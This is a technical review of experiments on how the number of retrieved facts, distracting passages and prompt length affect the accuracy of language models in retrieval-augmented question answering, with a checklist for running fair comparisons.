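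Faithfulness fell by 2.6 points. Under the stated definition, citing an irrelevant triple counts as faithful if the triple is in the prompt, so the fall suggests more citations that match nothing in the prompt. Canedo instead takes it to mean that the models cited irrelevant triples more often. Either way, a system that shows its evidence to users could get worse without any change in its accuracy.

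Replacing each question's triples with another question's, which removed the answer path, cut F1 from 0.579 to 0.005 when the prompt restricted the model to the provided facts, and from 0.627 to 0.231 when it also allowed the model's own knowledge. The accuracy that remained in the second case came from memory, since F1 was 0.551 on questions the models could already answer and 0.006 on the rest. Canedo concludes that designers should spend effort on recall and not on context precision. The experiments tested only complete and missing paths, so they cannot show what happens when a retriever finds only part of the path.

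### The same questions at every size

The experiment that compares distractors with none gave each question three prompts: the answer path alone, 25 triples and 50 triples. The first results suggested that cutting the prompt down to the answer path does harm:

| Triples in the prompt | Questions | F1, all questions that ran | F1, the 77 shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer path only | 125 | 0.591 | 0.752 |
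| 25 | 77 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| 50 | 105 | 0.649 | 0.730 |

The three conditions contained different questions. Canedo's program skipped a size for any question with too few triples to fill it. That rule alone cannot explain why fewer questions ran at 25 triples than at 50, so questions whose answer path is longer than 25 triples presumably dropped out as well. The 25-triple condition had no questions with more than three steps and averaged 1.49 steps, compared with 2.11 for the answer-path condition.

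The missing questions were hard. With the answer path alone, the 77 shared questions averaged 0.752 and all 125 averaged 0.591, so the other 48 must have averaged about 0.33. An arm that leaves out those 48 will score higher whatever its prompts contain. On the shared questions, the order of the arms reverses, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Asking the same questions in every arm also makes a comparison more precise. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong. Between a small K and a larger one, b questions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right. Among n questions, accuracy changes by (c − b)/n, with a standard error of roughly

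√(b + c) / n

If adding facts changes whether the model answers correctly on 100 of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the accuracy difference is 1 point and the 95% interval extends about 2 points each way. Testing each condition on a separate set of 1,000 questions, with accuracy near 60%, would give an interval of more than 4 points each way. If both conditions use the same 125 questions and 12 results change, the interval is about 5.4 points each way.

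Canedo measured a change of −0.016 from the answer path alone to 25 triples, with an interval from −0.075 to +0.029. That is consistent with no harm and also with a loss of 7 points. In the earlier WebQSP example, a fall of about 5 points in a1 was enough to cancel the gain from going from 10 to 30 triples, so a 7-point loss would make 10 triples the better choice. The scores were nearly identical (0.728, 0.727 and 0.725) without the two OpenAI models, which ran out of output tokens more often in some arms than in others.

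A separate experiment increased the number of triples from 50 to 200 on all 125 questions. F1 changed by +0.007, with an interval from −0.006 to +0.018. This is much stronger evidence because the interval excludes a loss of 1 point (0.01). But the added triples came from other questions, so they were easy distractors.

### The same instruction with and without facts

The second false effect came from the baseline without facts. The prompt with facts included an instruction to answer "using only the provided facts". To build the baseline, Canedo removed both the facts and this instruction, since it no longer seemed to apply. Without it, the models could answer from memory. Facts then appeared to help on easy questions and to do serious harm on questions that needed three or four steps.

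Canedo repeated the baseline with the original instruction and the words "No facts are available" in place of the triples. Averaged over all questions, F1 without facts was 0.299 when the models could answer freely and 0.035 under the instruction. The harm disappeared:

| F1 | Three steps (29 questions) | Four steps (12 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| facts, with the instruction | 0.311 | 0.208 |
| no facts, free to answer from memory | 0.39 | 0.545 |
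| no facts, with the instruction | 0.044 | 0.061 |

The first two rows differ in both the facts and the instruction, and the instruction has the larger effect. Canedo therefore retracted the finding that facts hurt. Comparing the first row with the third shows a gain of 0.268 at three steps and 0.147 at four, although the second gain could be chance with only 12 questions.

The retraction applies only to the cause. The bare model still answered the four-step questions better than this retrieval system did, and the facts may still have hurt. When the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge, F1 at four steps was 0.425 with facts, still below the 0.545 without them. However, the prompts in those two arms were also worded differently, and only four of the 12 questions had their complete answer in the prompt, so Canedo leaves open whether the facts did harm.

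The format of the triples can also affect accuracy. On one-step questions, F1 varied by 0.234 across the seven formats in the study. The two worst formats gave relations only as Wikidata codes, such as P166 for "award received". Switching to a more compact format partway through a sweep to fit more triples in would mix the effect of format with the effect of K.

Baek and colleagues did not fully match their instructions either, because they picked the better of two question wordings separately for each condition. For T0 11B on WebQSP with Wikidata, the published score of 44.20 without facts comes from the first wording, and the score of 58.73 with ten triples comes from the second. The published gain is 14.5 points. It would be 12.7 points with the first wording in both conditions and 19.9 with the second. Facts help in every case, but the size of the gain depends on the wording.

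### Scoring faults

Scoring rules can also create an apparent effect. Canedo tried to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is told to use only the provided facts and those facts are correct. Only the prompt with this instruction also required a line starting with "Answer:". The scoring program looked for that line and, if it was missing, tried to extract the answer from the free text. With this fallback, the instruction appeared to lower F1 by 0.045. When the same stored answers were scored without it, the instruction appeared to raise F1 by 0.039. Both results were statistically significant, and collecting more answers would not have resolved the contradiction. Canedo reported that the loss could not be measured with that scorer.

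The same thing can happen in a sweep over K, because facts change the form of the answer. T0 3B wrote 32 tokens on average without facts and 15 with ten triples, so a rule that depends on length will affect those two conditions differently.

Exact match marks a long answer wrong even if it contains the correct one. In Baek and colleagues' results on WebQSP with Freebase, AlexaTM with ten triples scored 67.67 by containment and 0.00 by exact match, while T0 11B, which tends to reply with just a name, scored 62.85 and 58.53, so the choice of rule changes which model looks better. Exact match also marks correct answers wrong when they are worded differently from the stored answer. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a WebQSP question about what the Australian dollar is called. Its stored answer is "AUD", so "Australian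 dollar" counts as wrong.

Containment has the opposite fault. *Not One Belief* (2026) points out that it gives credit for "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the correct answer is Hopper. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) adds that a model can raise its score by repeating many tokens from the prompt. A reader that copied out all K facts would score exactly recall at K, which never falls as K grows, so containment can hide distraction at large K. The rule in *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) is looser still because it accepts a match in either direction. Under that rule, "New" would pass for "New Orleans".

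A scorer can also cut answers short. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on yes/no questions about housing law and scored it as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Without any documents, the model scored −27.1 on its full answers and −90.0 when the scorer truncated them.

Using another language model as the judge does not reliably solve the problem. In *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), a judge marked between 11% and 65% of refusals to answer as correct, depending on the system. These errors matter when comparing values of K because a system that retrieves nothing refuses more often. When the judge scored the same 50 answers 20 times, its accuracy figure ranged from 0.30 to 0.38.

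The stored answers may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 test sets by hand and accepted only 52% of their WebQSP sample and 38% of their LC-QuAD sample. LC-QuAD supplied 82 of Canedo's questions. Zhang and colleagues object to "What does George Wilson do for a living?" because several well-known people and fictional characters have that name. Some errors give a model credit for copying an outdated triple and penalise it for answering correctly from memory. For example, WebQSP lists Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, though he left office in 2016.

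Finally, a supposed distractor may contain the answer. Adding it improves accuracy and hides any harm from the others. *A Single Pass* drew its distractors at random from passages for other questions, without checking them for the answer. The risk is small with unrelated passages and larger with similar ones. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examined cases in which no retrieved document was labelled relevant, although one contained the answer. In the sets built from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer websites, 63–69% of these cases involved a document that someone had selected as a hard distractor.

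*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) shows how to check that distractors are irrelevant. Its audit paired 50 distractors with their most similar questions and another 50 with random ones, with a limit of 5% relevant pairs set in advance. None of the 100 pairs was relevant, which puts the true rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. For the 50 similar pairs, which matter more, the upper bound is looser, at about 6%.

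### How far the result reaches

Canedo's finding applies to a reader that has the answer path and receives up to 200 triples. At 13 tokens per triple in plain prose, 200 triples take about 2,600 tokens, far fewer than the 128,000 that some other tests use. Nearly half of the triples in the 50-triple prompts were on the answer path, whereas a retriever that returns 50 triples for a question like Chilton's would supply one gold fact and 49 distractors. The 200-triple prompts come closer to that ratio, but their padding was unrelated to the question. Each set of replacement triples also came from a single other question, while a real retriever's errors may be more scattered.

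Even with the answer path, at least one correct answer was missing for 25 of the 117 questions whose answers could appear in a set of triples. For "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", the system linked the question to the wrong Alexander, so the triples concerned Alexander von Humboldt and the racing driver Jenson Button, among others. Extra triples can do little harm when the answer is already missing. But the precision result was the same on the 92 questions with complete answers (+0.004, from −0.027 to +0.037), so missing answers do not explain it.

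A larger matched test found some harm. Pham Van and Tran gave 3,400 multiple-choice questions to several retrieval systems, all with the same reader, and changed only the knowledge graph behind each question. When they added entities of the same type as the answer, plain retrieval's score fell from 68.5% to 64.4%, and that of RAPTOR, which retrieves from a tree of summaries, fell from 68.0% to 58.1%. Removing the answer lowered plain retrieval's score to 40.7%. They conclude that distractors do little, which is fair compared with missing answers. But a 4-point loss over 3,400 questions is hard to attribute to chance, and the choice between 10 and 30 triples depends on differences of about that size. Some of the loss may come from retrieval rather than the reader, because the added entities can change what each system selects.

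### Which older comparisons hold the questions fixed

Baek and colleagues used the same questions at every K, so differences in question difficulty do not explain the drop for OPT beyond ten triples. Their split by correct and incorrect retrieval is weaker evidence because the two groups contain different questions. They also do not state whether the no-facts score reported beside each group covers the same questions or the whole test set. If it covers the whole set, the questions with failed retrieval may be harder. Their test of the words "might be" is sounder because it compares two wordings on the same questions with the same triples.

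To match questions across sizes, Dai and colleagues removed before the experiment any whose answer path they could not extend by two rounds of neighbours. This keeps the comparison fair but excludes questions whose paths contain numbers and similar values.

They also damaged the graphs in two ways, deleting a share of the entities or replacing them with unrelated ones. Replacement adds false facts as well as removing true ones, so the difference between the two results roughly measures the harm from irrelevant material. That difference was small. On LC-QuAD, ChatGPT's score fell from 50.60 to 40.78 when half the entities were missing and to 40.28 when half were wrong. Most of the loss came from the missing facts in both cases, although Dai and colleagues emphasize that replacement does more damage.

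### A checklist for a fair sweep

The sweep itself is simple: choose several values of K, including 0, and measure accuracy at each. These steps guard against the errors above.

1. Ask every question at every K. If a question cannot reach one of the sizes, leave it out of all of them and report how many questions this removed and whether they were harder.
2. Keep the instruction, the format, the order of the facts and the output limit the same throughout. At K = 0, keep the instruction and state that no facts are available. Add a second run at K = 0 with a free prompt if the real choice includes using no retrieval.
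3. Run the sweep twice, once with whatever the retriever returns and once with the gold facts fixed and only distractors added. The first run gives the overall accuracy, and the second shows whether a1 falls. Report recall at each K beside them.
4. Take the distractors from the retriever that the finished system will use. Read a sample of them for hidden answers, starting with those closest to the question.
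5. Store the full answers and score them with both a strict and a lenient rule. If the two rules disagree about the direction of the effect, read the answers before drawing a conclusion. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), each score carries a record of the method that produced it, which makes such disagreements easy to trace.
6. Count blank answers, cut-off answers and refusals at each K. In Canedo's study, 971 answers from the two OpenAI models came back empty because hidden reasoning had used up the 2,048-token limit, and those questions had to run again with a higher one.
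7. Check a sample of the stored answers, especially for questions about current facts.
8. Repeat the runs. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, generated each answer three times when they compared two retrieval systems on 100 questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the difference in correctness was +0.060 under one grading method and −0.010 under another, and −0.118 with a different language model writing the answers.
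9. Report the difference between two values of K question by question, with an interval, and state the largest loss that the interval allows. Compare that loss with the fall in a1 that would cancel the gain in recall. If the interval includes it, the test needs more questions before it can settle the choice of K.

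## Which irrelevant facts distract a model

An experimenter can test whether distractors lower a1 by adding them to a prompt that already contains the gold fact, but the result depends on the choice of distractors. Most researchers distinguish roughly three kinds. The table gives a passage of each kind for the question "Which film has the song 'On the Road Again'?" The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, whose producer asked the singer Willie Nelson to write the song.

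| Kind of irrelevant fact | Example |
|---|---|
| random filler, unconnected with the question | the version history of the Android phone software |
| same topic, without the answer | two other Nelson songs and the films that used them |
| a plausible wrong answer | the mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* |

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) use the last two passages as an example in *The Distracting Effect*. They gave each one, together with the gold passage, to Falcon 3 3B, a small open model. The model answered correctly with the passage about other songs, but it answered "Smokey and the Bandit II" with the passage about the mistaken belief, even though that passage describes the belief as mistaken.

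Both of these are hard distractors. A true fact can also suggest a wrong answer. For example, Alex Chilton's birthplace could mislead a model asked where he died.

### One needless sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested models on arithmetic word problems without a retriever. They chose 100 school-level problems that at least one prompting method could solve, and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question. For example, one problem gives Jessica's age relative to Claire's and asks for Jessica's age, and the added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago.

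The sentences varied in topic, in whether they mentioned someone connected with the problem, and in whether their number was similar in size to the others. This produced 58,052 problems. Shi and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2022, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on a sample of 4,000. The main prompt contained a worked example so that the model wrote out its steps before answering (chain-of-thought prompting).

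The extra sentence lowered the accuracy of code-davinci-002 from 95.0% to 72.4%, and that of text-davinci-003 from 80.0% to 68.4%. The kind of sentence mattered. These are the scores for code-davinci-002:

| Property of the added sentence | Accuracy if yes | Accuracy if no |
|---|---|---|
| on the topic of the problem | 63.1 | 80.7 |
| mentions someone connected with the problem | 68.3 | 76.6 |
| contains a number of similar size | 70.2 | 74.6 |

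Part of the overall drop comes from the researchers keeping only problems that a model had solved. Almost any rewording would have caused a few wrong answers. This selection doesn't explain the gap of nearly 18 points between on-topic and off-topic sentences, because both groups use the same base problems.

Shi and colleagues also report that code-davinci-002 solved every version of only 6 of the 100 problems, where each version had a different added sentence. This test is strict because the sample had about 40 versions of each problem. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 40 right for only 13% of problems.

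The distractor often appeared in the model's working. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, and the question is how much Maria spends on soap in a year. The added sentence was about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months. Under a prompt that breaks the problem into smaller questions, the model wrote that Maria buys soap every ten months and answered $960 instead of $48.

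### Random passages that seemed to help

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, reported that hard distractors lower accuracy but random passages can raise it. They took 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, put the gold passage in every prompt and added either hard distractors or random passages. The hard distractors were the retriever's highest-ranked passages that did not contain the answer, and the random ones came from anywhere in Wikipedia. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and MPT, each with about 7 billion weights, and the smaller Phi-2. The table gives Llama 2's accuracy in percent with the gold passage next to the question.

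| Passages added to the gold one | Hard distractors | Random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 37.2 | 55.8 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

Adding one random passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy by almost 8 points. Adding more reversed this loss, and at best accuracy ended about 2 points above its starting level. MPT improved more, from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages, while Falcon did not improve. When the gold passage was far from the question or in the middle of the prompt, random passages lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27 points.

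The largest gains came from adding random passages to the retrieved ones. With four retrieved passages, adding 15 random ones raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%, a relative gain of 35%. Accuracy was even higher with Reddit posts (27.9%) or strings of random words (26.3%) in place of the random passages.

Earlier work had linked very concentrated attention to degenerate output, and Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that random text stops attention from concentrating too narrowly. They found that adding random passages tripled the entropy of the attention weights, which is higher when attention is more evenly spread. They did not regard their explanation as settled.

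Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, give a simpler explanation. The original prompt told the model to answer in at most five tokens and to write "NO-RES" if no passage contained the answer, and the program cut off every answer at 15 tokens. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced the gain under these settings. They then removed both instructions, put the prompt in the chat format each model was trained on, and allowed 100 tokens. The table compares accuracy with the gold passage alone and with 14 random passages added.

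| Reader | Original prompt and limit: gold only | with 14 random | Relaxed prompt and limit: gold only | with 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Under the relaxed settings, every model scored far higher, and adding 14 random passages lowered each score by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Llama 3 had gained a large amount from random passages under the original settings because they made a formatting fault rarer. With the gold passage alone, 73.6% of its answers were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, and nearly all of those were wrong. Llama 2 often hit the token limit or wrote "NO-RES" when the answer was in the prompt.

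The one remaining gain was in Qwen 2.5, which improved from 76.1% to 78.4% with 14 random passages under a more softly worded instruction. Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon 3 lost between 0.5 and 1.3 points and Llama 2 lost 5, so this only weakly supports the original finding.

Mazuryk and colleagues also reproduced the harm from hard distractors: Llama 2's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 42.8% when one was added. But they tried the relaxed settings only with random passages. Some of the 14-point loss may therefore come from cut-off answers and refusals, so designers should not use it as an estimate of how much accuracy one hard distractor takes away today.

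Related text can even help. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B had to continue the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of". Its top choices were words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia's primary language came first, the top choices became "Spanish" and similar words. The added sentence did not contain the answer, but it made clear what kind of word should come next. Unrelated or random text slightly lowered the model's score for the correct word, except in the version trained to follow instructions.

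### Measuring how strongly a passage distracts

Amiraz and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind *The Power of Noise*, replaced the division into random and distracting passages with a score. They give the model a question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to answer from the passage or to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is not there. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the model does not decline:

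DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A score near 0 means that the model almost certainly treats the passage as useless, and a score near 1 means that it will almost certainly answer anyway. Computing the score takes little compute because the model only has to process the prompt. However, a high score can mean either that the passage misled the model or that the model ignored the instruction and answered from parametric knowledge. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score only to compare passages for the same question.

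They collected irrelevant passages for about 4,700 questions from four sets, discarding any that contained or implied the answer. Some came from a retriever. Others they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write, in four styles:

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| related topic | for the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born, the birth date of his son Robert |
| hypothetical | for the traditional gift on a fifth anniversary, a custom supposedly followed in ancient Rome |
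| negation | a wrong answer described as a common misconception |
| uncertain statement | a theory of how the pyramids "may have been built" |

Among the written passages, uncertain statements were the most distracting and related-topic passages the least. Passages from a retriever were among the most distracting overall, and the higher the retriever ranked an irrelevant passage, the more distracting it was. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the retriever's top results, made the irrelevant passages in the first few places more distracting. This supports Jin and colleagues' view that stronger retrievers return harder distractors. Because lower-ranked irrelevant passages distract less, raising K from 10 to 20 usually adds milder distractors than those already in the prompt.

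Seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights ranked the passages very similarly, which suggests that the power to distract belongs largely to the passage. To see how the score relates to accuracy, Amiraz and colleagues put one weakly distracting passage (score below 0.2) or one strongly distracting passage (above 0.8) beside the gold passage for questions from Natural Questions. They tried both orders and averaged the results. These are four of the seven models:

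| Reader | Accuracy with the gold passage only | Points lost with a weakly distracting passage | Points lost with a strongly distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |

Across all seven models, a strongly distracting passage lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points and a weakly distracting one by 0.5 to 5.4. The 70B model's scores fell least with the strongly distracting passage, but the 5.9-point drop was still larger than the 5-point fall in a1 that cancelled the gain from increasing the number of triples from 10 to 30 in the WebQSP example.

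Distractors also lower performance on questions that need several facts. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) gave Flan-T5-XL, an older encoder-decoder model, all the passages needed for each question, then added one distractor. Performance fell by more than 26% on questions that need two passages, and by about 14% on those that need three or four.

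### Wrong answers and refusals

Random and hard distractors also lead to different errors. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, examined the vector a model computes for the last token of the prompt, which it uses to predict the first token of the answer. They tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 17B and Qwen3-Next 80B on 200 questions from each of four sets. Random passages were retrieved for a different question. For each model, they separated easy questions, which it could answer without passages, from hard questions.

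The table shows what Gemma 3 did with a single passage on 150 easy questions from TriviaQA, in percent of answers.

| Passage in the prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| hard distractor | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 |
| random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 |

The model knew the answers to all of these questions, yet one random passage made it refuse to answer almost every time. Hard distractors produced many more wrong answers than random passages did. Most of the refusals come from the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The version of Gemma 3 without that training still answered 89.4% of the questions correctly with a random passage and 79.5% with a hard distractor. Random passages and hard distractors can therefore reduce a0, the accuracy when retrieval fails, by similar amounts, but random passages are still better for a system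 that must avoid wrong answers.

The model's internal vectors fit this pattern. Random passages moved the vector far from its position for the question alone, and the further it moved, the more often the model declined to answer. In Llama 4, prompts with random passages had separated from prompts with relevant passages by layer 23. Prompts with hard distractors overlapped with the relevant ones until about layer 35 and were still partly mixed with them at the last layer.

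Yeh and Li also put one relevant passage among three others, in random order. They conclude that the relevant passage keeps performance largely intact, whatever the others are. Their scores support this for random passages. These lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average across 24 combinations of model, question set and difficulty, and raised it in eight of them. But three hard distractors lowered accuracy in all 24, by 9.6 points on average. Some of the groups contain only 40 to 50 questions, so individual figures are unreliable.

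### Look-alike documents of equal length

Hard distractors and random passages may also differ in length, which could account for part of the gap. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a test designed to remove this difference. The test used 270 questions about 85 long documents, such as reports and manuals. Each question came with its source document, which appeared alone, alongside two or four look-alikes, or alongside two or four random documents. The look-alikes were real documents on the same topic, found by search and checked by a model and by hand to make sure they did not contain the answer. The random documents were look-alikes for other questions, so both groups came from the same pool of documents of 10 to 40 pages.

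Another language model judged the answers. Accuracy in percent was:

| Documents added to the source | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| two look-alikes | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| two random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| four look-alikes | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| four random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

Two look-alikes lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy by 3.0 points more than two random documents did, and four lowered it by 4.1 points more than four random documents. The difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pooled the results for two and four documents (p = 0.016). Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy barely changed. Grok 4.3's accuracy fell 6 points with four look-alikes, but it also fell nearly 4 points with four random documents.

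These effects are small and come from a single run of each condition. On 270 questions, GPT-5 mini's drop from 76.3% to 70.7% amounts to 15 answers. The typical prompt with look-alikes was also longer than the one with random documents, by 11% with two documents and 6% with four, so length may explain a little of the gap. Still, the losses from adding dozens of pages of documents were no larger than those Amiraz and colleagues measured with one short, strongly distracting passage.

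### Whether reasoning protects a model

Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In principle, this gives them a chance to notice that a fact is irrelevant and set it aside. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven such models on 11 sets of tasks, including question answering, mathematics and the use of tools. Each task appeared on its own, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a hard distractor that a language model had written for that question. The researchers removed examples whose distractor might help. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts, the scores were:

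| Reader | No distractor | Random document | Written hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 |

A random document lowered scores by 2 to 15 points, and a written hard distractor lowered them by 13 to 54. The drop varied greatly between question sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, another set of questions that need several facts, but only from 65.6 to 64.0 on SealQA.

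Lee and colleagues report that distractors reduce average scores by up to 80%. That figure is for the distilled 8B model and uses the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can lower sharply, in this case 0.8 on one tool-use task. With the ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the drop is about 45%. The distractors were also tailored to each question, unlike real retrieval results, so the losses resemble a worst case more than a typical one.

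In a separate analysis, Lee and colleagues sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by how similar the distractor was to the question. As similarity rose, the models wrote longer chains of reasoning and gave fewer correct answers. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so input length alone does not explain the extra reasoning. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models mistook similar distractors for useful information and used the extra steps to reason about them.

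This does not prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors. A confusing distractor could both lengthen the reasoning and make the answer wrong, and the longer reasoning might even have prevented some mistakes. Testing this would require running the same model on the same questions and distractors with reasoning switched on and off, which none of these studies did.

Reasoning does not reliably protect a model from distractors, and it can lead the model to use one in its answer, as the soap problem showed in 2023. But models that reason don't always lose much accuracy. In the *MUDDLE* test, at a medium reasoning setting, real look-alike documents lowered GPT-5 mini's score by at most 6 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash's by at most 2. The difference from *Lost in the Noise* is probably due more to the distractors than to the reasoning.

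Shi and colleagues raised code-davinci-002's accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1% by sampling 20 solutions to each problem instead of one and taking the most common answer. At least one of the 20 solutions was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so the added sentence had made correct reasoning less likely but not impossible.

Training can also change how a model uses its reasoning steps. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B with a reward for correct answers, which raised its average score with hard distractors from 24.6 to 31.5. Adding a reward for picking out useful information while reasoning raised the score to 33.4 and made the model's reasoning less likely to follow a distractor. Models with a retriever and a calculator did better than reasoning models without tools on clean tasks but worse on tasks with distractors, because an early mistake affected later steps and led to more searches, which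 brought in more irrelevant text.

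## How much harm comes from distractors and how much from length

An irrelevant fact gives the model another possible source of error and also makes the prompt longer. If distractors cause most of the harm, a designer should improve the retriever or filter its results. If length causes most of it, cutting any text would help, even harmless text, and so would a more compact format. Varying only K, the number of retrieved facts, doesn't separate the two effects, because distractors and length both increase with K. An experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

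### Length without distraction

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened prompts by putting up to 30,000 tokens of nearly empty filler between the evidence at the start and the question at the end. In the simplest task, variable summing, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the model had to add three of them. The other tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

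The filler was either essays, representing ordinary irrelevant text, or whitespace. In another version, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it and it only increased the distance between evidence and question. They also put the whitespace before the evidence, so the evidence was right next to the question. The table gives the points lost with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Reader and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Whitespace | Masked filler | Whitespace before the evidence |
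|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, variable summing | 96.0 | 85.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 87.5 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 19.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 63.2 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 57.3 | 47.6 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Mistral 7B, variable summing | 68.0 | 66.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 70.0 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 15.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 54.1 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
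| Mistral 7B, HumanEval | 34.8 | 34.8 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |

(The first column comes from the whitespace runs. The baselines of the other runs differ from it by up to 6 points.)

Whitespace lowered accuracy less than essays did in every row. The difference is a rough measure of distraction, and it varies greatly between tasks. Whitespace accounts for more than four fifths of Llama's drop on MMLU but less than a third of Mistral's on HumanEval, so these results don't give a fixed split between length and distraction.

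The models could still reproduce the evidence. When Du and colleagues separately asked them to recite the evidence and the question word for word, Llama did so perfectly for 97% of the MMLU problems, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of essays. Its accuracy in answering the problems fell by 24 points when the essays were added.

Whitespace tokens still take up some attention, but accuracy also fell by 8 to 50 points with masked tokens, which take up none. This leaves position as the cause. Du and colleagues link the loss to a positional bias that models acquire in training. Moving the evidence next to the question reduced Llama's loss on variable summing from 48 points to 20, so more than half of that loss depended on the distance between them. On MMLU the move made almost no difference.

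Mistral's result on GSM8K with whitespace is doubtful because the sample may have been small. All the figures in that row are even whole numbers, unlike those in the other GSM8K rows, which suggests a sample of perhaps 50 questions. The losses were much smaller with masked filler and with whitespace before the evidence.

The larger commercial models lost less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved every variable-summing problem at every length. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3 on HumanEval and 1 on MMLU. Gemini's GSM8K accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.8% with 15,000 tokens and 89.4% with 30,000. On HumanEval it lost 11 points at 7,500 tokens but only 2 at 30,000.

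The Claude model, listed as 3.7 Sonnet in the text and 3.5 in the results table, fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model was probably refusing or answering in a format the scorer did not accept. Its figures for variable summing are identical to those for HumanEval, so at least one of the two rows must contain a copying error.

Few prompts with retrieved facts reach 30,000 tokens, which would hold about 2,300 triples at 13 tokens each. With 3,750 tokens of whitespace, the length of about 290 triples, Llama lost 0.4 points on GSM8K, 5 on variable summing, 10.4 on HumanEval and 11.5 on MMLU. Length can therefore reduce the accuracy of small models from 2024 even at a size that a retrieval system might reach.

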